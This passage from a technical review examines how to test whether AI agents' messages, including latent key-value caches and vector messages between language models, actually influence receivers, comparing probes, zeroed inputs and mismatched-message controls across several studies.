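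The CIC was close to its minimum in all three versions. It was within 2% of the minimum in 89.3% of two-move games and 99.9% of eight-move games. Mutual information should be zero when the message has no effect, but Lowe and colleagues give minimums of 1.386, 1.792 and 2.303. These are the natural logarithms of 4, 6 and 10, the numbers of available symbols, so the calculation probably added a constant. Subtracting it leaves an average influence of 0.022 nats in the two-move game and about zero in the eight-move game.

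The calculation has to stay within one game because averaging over games can hide an agent's use of messages. Suppose one agent always announces its move truthfully, and the other always makes the best reply. The best reply depends on the rewards, which change from game to game, so over many games each announcement precedes both replies equally often. The correlation between message and reply is then zero, although the second agent relies on every message. An earlier measure, instantaneous coordination, misses this reliance for the same reason.

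CIC can also miss a receiver's sensitivity to messages. If the sender is certain to send one particular symbol in a given game, all the others have zero weight and the mutual information is zero, even if the receiver would have reacted strongly to another symbol. This doesn't explain the low values in the two-move game, where the senders still chose their symbols quite randomly.

The reward table already made the opponent's move predictable, so the receiver had little to gain from listening. Removing the message hardly reduced the accuracy of the action probes, either for small networks trained on the receiver's inputs or for linear probes on its last hidden layer.

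Replacing the messages with zeros is an unreliable test of listening, because the unfamiliar input can make a receiver fail even if the real messages carry no information. To compare rewards, Lowe and colleagues recommend training one set of agents with the channel and another from scratch without it. Cao and colleagues made this kind of comparison.

If every weight on the receiver's message inputs is zero, the receiver cannot be using the messages. But nonzero weights don't show that it is using them, because in these games the message weights were about as large as the weights on the rewards, and the messages still had almost no effect.

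### The mismatched-message test

A mismatched message is a real message that the sender produced in a different game. The researcher runs the receiver twice in every game, once with its own message and once with a mismatched one, and compares how often it succeeds:

content effect = E[*Y* | own message] − E[*Y* | mismatched message]

Here *Y* is 1 if the receiver answers correctly and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over games. If the mismatched messages come from shuffling the messages among games so that no game keeps its own, the receiver gets the same set of messages in both conditions, and none is of a type it has never encountered. Only the pairing of messages with games differs, so only the pairing can cause a difference in the average.

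The shuffled-message control for probes reassigns messages in the same way, except that the researcher retrains the probe and must leave the receiver unchanged.

In the first card game, a receiver that answers "red" to A and B and "blue" to C and D is right in 77% of the test games. With mismatched messages, it would be right in about 51%. A receiver that always answers "red" scores 60% either way, so the test correctly shows that message content has no effect on its answers.

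The test would also work for the negotiators. The researcher would give A the message that B sent in another game with the same pool. If A believes it and assigns each item type to whichever agent seems to value it more, the pair can expect about 87% of the maximum reward, compared with 93% if A ignored B. A mismatched message can mislead a receiver that listens, so it is not a neutral substitute for silence.

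Reshuffling keeps the messages familiar, but the combination of message and game may still be new to the receiver. For example, the receiver could get a message that cherries are valuable in a game with no cherries. Drawing mismatched messages from games with the same task inputs reduces this problem.

A content effect of zero also has two possible explanations. The message may fail to deliver its content, or the receiver may not need it. Testing the same channel in a task that the receiver cannot solve alone can distinguish between these explanations.

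### When only the sender has the facts

*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) ran both kinds of task on language models that pass on their key-value caches, the intermediate results they store while processing text. In LatentMAS, a system whose agents are copies of one model, the sender's cache goes in front of the receiver's own, so the receiver can use the sender's computations almost as if they were its own.

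For each question in the first task, Cheng and colleagues generated four facts from random strings, such as "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The sender got the facts, and the receiver got only a question that named one signal word and asked which of four entities kept it. No model could have learned the answer in training, so the receiver had to get it from the sender.

They tested LatentMAS, C2C and KVComm, all with Qwen3-8B as the receiver. C2C uses a trained network to translate one model's cache into a form another model can use. KVComm relays only some of the layers, here 11 of 36. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 500 in each of three runs. Guessing would get about 125.

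| What the receiver gets | LatentMAS | C2C | KVComm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts as text | 500, 500, 500 | 499, 498, 500 | 499, 499, 499 |
| Its own question's cache | 500, 500, 500 | 114, 114, 117 | 165, 153, 156 |
| Another question's cache | 53, 60, 53 | 104, 111, 126 | 111, 117, 111 |
| A cache made from irrelevant facts | 126, 122, 117 | 99, 108, 113 | 127, 124, 106 |
| A cache of zeros | 8, 11, 8 | 29, 26, 35 | 126, 119, 119 |

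With LatentMAS, the receiver answered every question correctly when it was given the cache for that question. When it was given another question's cache, it did worse than guessing because it followed the wrong facts. About 64% of its answers matched the correct answer to the other question, compared with 21% to 23% when the cache came from irrelevant facts. The cache's content also had a large effect in four other models, although Mistral-Nemo-12B got only about 85% right when given the cache for the question it was asked.

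These results also show, without a probe, that the cache contains the facts, because the receiver could not have named the right entity 1,500 times in a row without extracting them. But a probe's success would not show that the receiver could extract them.

The C2C receiver did much worse with zeros than with any real cache, but which real cache it got made no detectable difference. With the cache for the question being asked, it scored 2.0 and 0.6 percentage points higher than with another question's cache in the first two runs, and 1.8 points lower in the third. Cheng and colleagues suspected that lists of random strings might be too unlike the ordinary text C2C's translator was trained on, so they put the facts into sentences. The gap remained small and inconsistent. They don't claim that C2C transmits nothing, and an effect of a few points could go undetected in three runs of 500 questions.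 They also tested only one released pair of models.

KVComm fell in between. In every run, the receiving agent scored 7.2 to 10.8 points higher with the cache from the question it was answering than with one from another question, about a tenth of the effect in LatentMAS. The conditions were favourable, because Cheng and colleagues chose the layers using practice questions of the same type.

A probe would help explain C2C's low scores. The translator may lose the facts, or it may preserve them in a form that the receiver can't use. If a probe on the translated cache identified the right entity, the problem would be in the receiver. Cheng and colleagues report no such probe. The "construction probes" in their appendix test whether the answers can be guessed from how the questions are built, and the best guessing rule got 28.6% right.

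### Gains that survive the wrong message

The second kind of task came from ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver gets the whole question and may be able to answer it alone. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Cheng and colleagues measured the following accuracies for Qwen3-8B in LatentMAS, averaged over five runs of 500 questions.

| Cache relayed to the receiver | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Its own question's | 75.2% |
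| Another question's | 74.8% |
| None | 64.2% |
| Zeros | 60.5% |
| Noise with matched mean and variance | 0% |

Replacing the question's own cache with another question's lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points, which suggests that the sender's reasoning about the question adds little. Replacing it with zeros lowers accuracy by 14.7 points, so a researcher who tried only zeros might conclude that this reasoning was valuable. Of those 14.7 points, 3.7 are damage from the zeros, since the receiver does better with no cache at all, and another 10.6 come from having any real cache, whichever question it belongs to. The matched noise is even more misleading because it reduces accuracy to zero, so comparing it with the question's own cache would suggest that the content adds 75 points.

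Formatting is part of what a cache about the wrong patient can contribute. Cheng and colleagues count an answer as wrong if their program can't find a choice in it. This happened to 554 of the 2,500 answers without a cache, and to only 34 with the real one. Among the answers the program could read, the receiver was right about 82% of the time without a cache and 76% with one. This suggests that formatting could account for the entire gain. It doesn't prove that the cache made the receiver's medical judgement worse, because the unreadable answers may have been to harder questions.

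Elsewhere the relay lowered scores. On ARC-Challenge science questions, the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 95.6% alone, 88.3% with the real cache and 88.1% with a cache from another question.

Because failing to find a content effect doesn't show that it is negligible, Cheng and colleagues tested whether the effect lay within 2.8 points of zero. That margin is the average gain that LatentMAS's developers report over a text-based version. All seven combinations of Qwen3 model and benchmark passed. However, the margin is generous for MedQA, where the developers report a gain of only 0.3 points. The 90% confidence interval there ran from −1.3 to 2.1 points, which doesn't rule out that content produced the whole gain.

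Zhang and Emu applied a similar test to LatentMAS and split its benefit into two parts:

gain over no message = (mismatched − none) + (own − mismatched)

The receiver's gain from a message has two parts, the gain it would get from another question's message and the content effect. For each question, the receiver got four mismatched messages of similar length, and the results were averaged.

| Model and benchmark | Questions | Total gain | Kept by another question's message | Content effect |
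|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | 60 | 15.00 | 8.33 | 6.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 40 | 10.00 | 8.13 | 1.88 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | −1.00 | −6.17 | 5.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 60 | 1.67 | 3.96 | −2.29 |

On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, more than half of the smaller model's gain came from receiving a message at all, whichever problem it was about. On GSM8K, which has easier arithmetic problems, the total of −1.00 combines a loss from receiving any message with a gain from receiving the right one, so the small total doesn't mean that the channel hardly matters.

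The samples are very small. For Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, 6.67 points is four questions out of 60 in a single run, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.42 to 12.50 points. Cheng and colleagues also found a positive content effect for Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, but it was only 1.5 points with 500 questions and five runs. They found none for Qwen3-8B. There is therefore some evidence that the smaller model's effect is positive, but its size is uncertain.

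Even if the message's content has a real effect, that doesn't necessarily mean the receiver learned something from another agent. Zhang and Emu also let the receiver write its own message, using the same amount of computation. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B scored 2 points higher with its own message than with the sender's, though the difference could be due to chance. Both agents were copies of the same model and had the same question, so the message may have helped mainly as extra thinking about the problem.

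Zhang and Emu don't publish values for their probe-like measure of signalling, which tests whether the message reveals that the sender's answer is correct. So their results can't show whether messages that are easier to decode have larger content effects.

### Four combinations of results

Since a probe and a mismatched-message test can disagree, four outcomes are possible.

| Probe beats its baselines? | Mismatched messages change behaviour? | What this implies |
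|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The messages carry information about the target, and the receiver uses something in them, though possibly something else. |
| Yes | No | The target is readable but has no effect in these games. It may be a by-product of shared features, or the receiver may already know it. |
| No | Yes | The receiver uses information that the probe missed, because the target was wrong, the probe was too simple or there were too few games. |
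| No | No | Neither test detects communication. The channel may be empty, or its content may be unrelated to the target and unnecessary in these games. |

Lowe and colleagues' agents belong in the second row. A "no" in the second column applies only to the games tested. In LatentMAS, the same relay between copies of Qwen3-8B had an enormous content effect when only the sender knew the facts, but Cheng and colleagues detected none on MedQA. Researchers worried about what agents could tell each other should therefore test them in situations where the receiver needs the information.

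The first row is the hardest to interpret. Suppose a sender sees cards that vary in colour and size, and sends one symbol for the colour and another for the size. The receiver has to name the size. A probe for colour scores 100%, and mismatched messages reduce the receiver's success from 100% to 50%. Both tests are positive even though the receiver ignores the colour.

To find out whether the receiver uses the colour, the researcher can swap messages only between cards that have the same size but different colours. This receiver's answers would not change. In the negotiation game, the researcher could replay B's turn with a higher utility for peppers, deliver the new message to A, and check whether A gives B the peppers more often. If the message changes but A's proposals don't, A is not using B's report about peppers in that game.

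### Replacing one fact

In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of replacing a single fact. A diffusion language model starts with masked text and fills it in over several passes, so an agent can send part of its internal state before it finishes its answer. Each message in the study consisted of four vectors of 128 numbers.

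In their first task, answering a question required a chain of two to four facts, split between two agents. The receiver, a small model called Tiny-A2D, was right 72.9% of the time with the matching message, 9.3% with a mismatched one and 8.6% with none. The researchers then changed one of the sender's facts but none of the receiver's information. The receiver changed its answer in 89.4% of cases, and in 72.9% it gave the answer that the new fact implied. This is much stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy that the receiver uses the message, because the new fact implies a specific answer.

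A second task, with the larger Dream-7B, shows how a probe could miss an essential message. One agent knew which of ten slots it needed, and the other had the codes for all ten. The first agent had to request a slot before the second could reply with the code. Success was 100% with this exchange and 10.8% when the agents could communicate only once, at the end. The request can't reveal the code, because the first agent doesn't know it. A probe that looked for the final answer in the first message would therefore score no better than its baselines.

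The third task used school science questions from the QASC dataset, with each agent given one of the two supporting facts. Accuracy was 80.8% with the receiver's own messages, 72.6% with no messages and 46.8% with mismatched ones. The messages therefore improved accuracy by 8.2 points. The content effect, which measures how strongly the receiver depends on the messages' content, was much larger at 34.0 points because it also includes the 25.8 points lost when mismatched messages misled the receiver. The mismatched messages were especially misleading because the researchers chose them from questions with a different correct answer.

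Gazzaev and colleagues kept the language models frozen and used labels to train the parts that write and read the messages, rather than leaving the agents to invent their own communication system. For Dream-7B, they trained the encoder together with a classifier that had to recover the requested slot, the code or the correct answer from the message. That classifier is in effect a probe built into the training, so a later probe that found the same information would only confirm that the training had worked. For Tiny-A2D, they also used mismatched messages in training so that the receiver would learn to distinguish them from its own.

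Similarly, the system that Du and colleagues built rewards the receiver during training for producing different outputs when it gets a message from another task. On household tasks in a text-based simulator, a receiver based on Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 70.5% of the time with the right message, 61.4% with one from another task and 62.1% with none. On tasks in unfamiliar settings, the figures were 65.4%, 61.9% and 62.2%. But random vectors with the same mean and covariance as the real message reached 64.9% in the unfamiliar settings, within the margin of error of the real message's score. So even when a receiver is trained to be sensitive to content, little of its gain on new tasks may come from the message's content.
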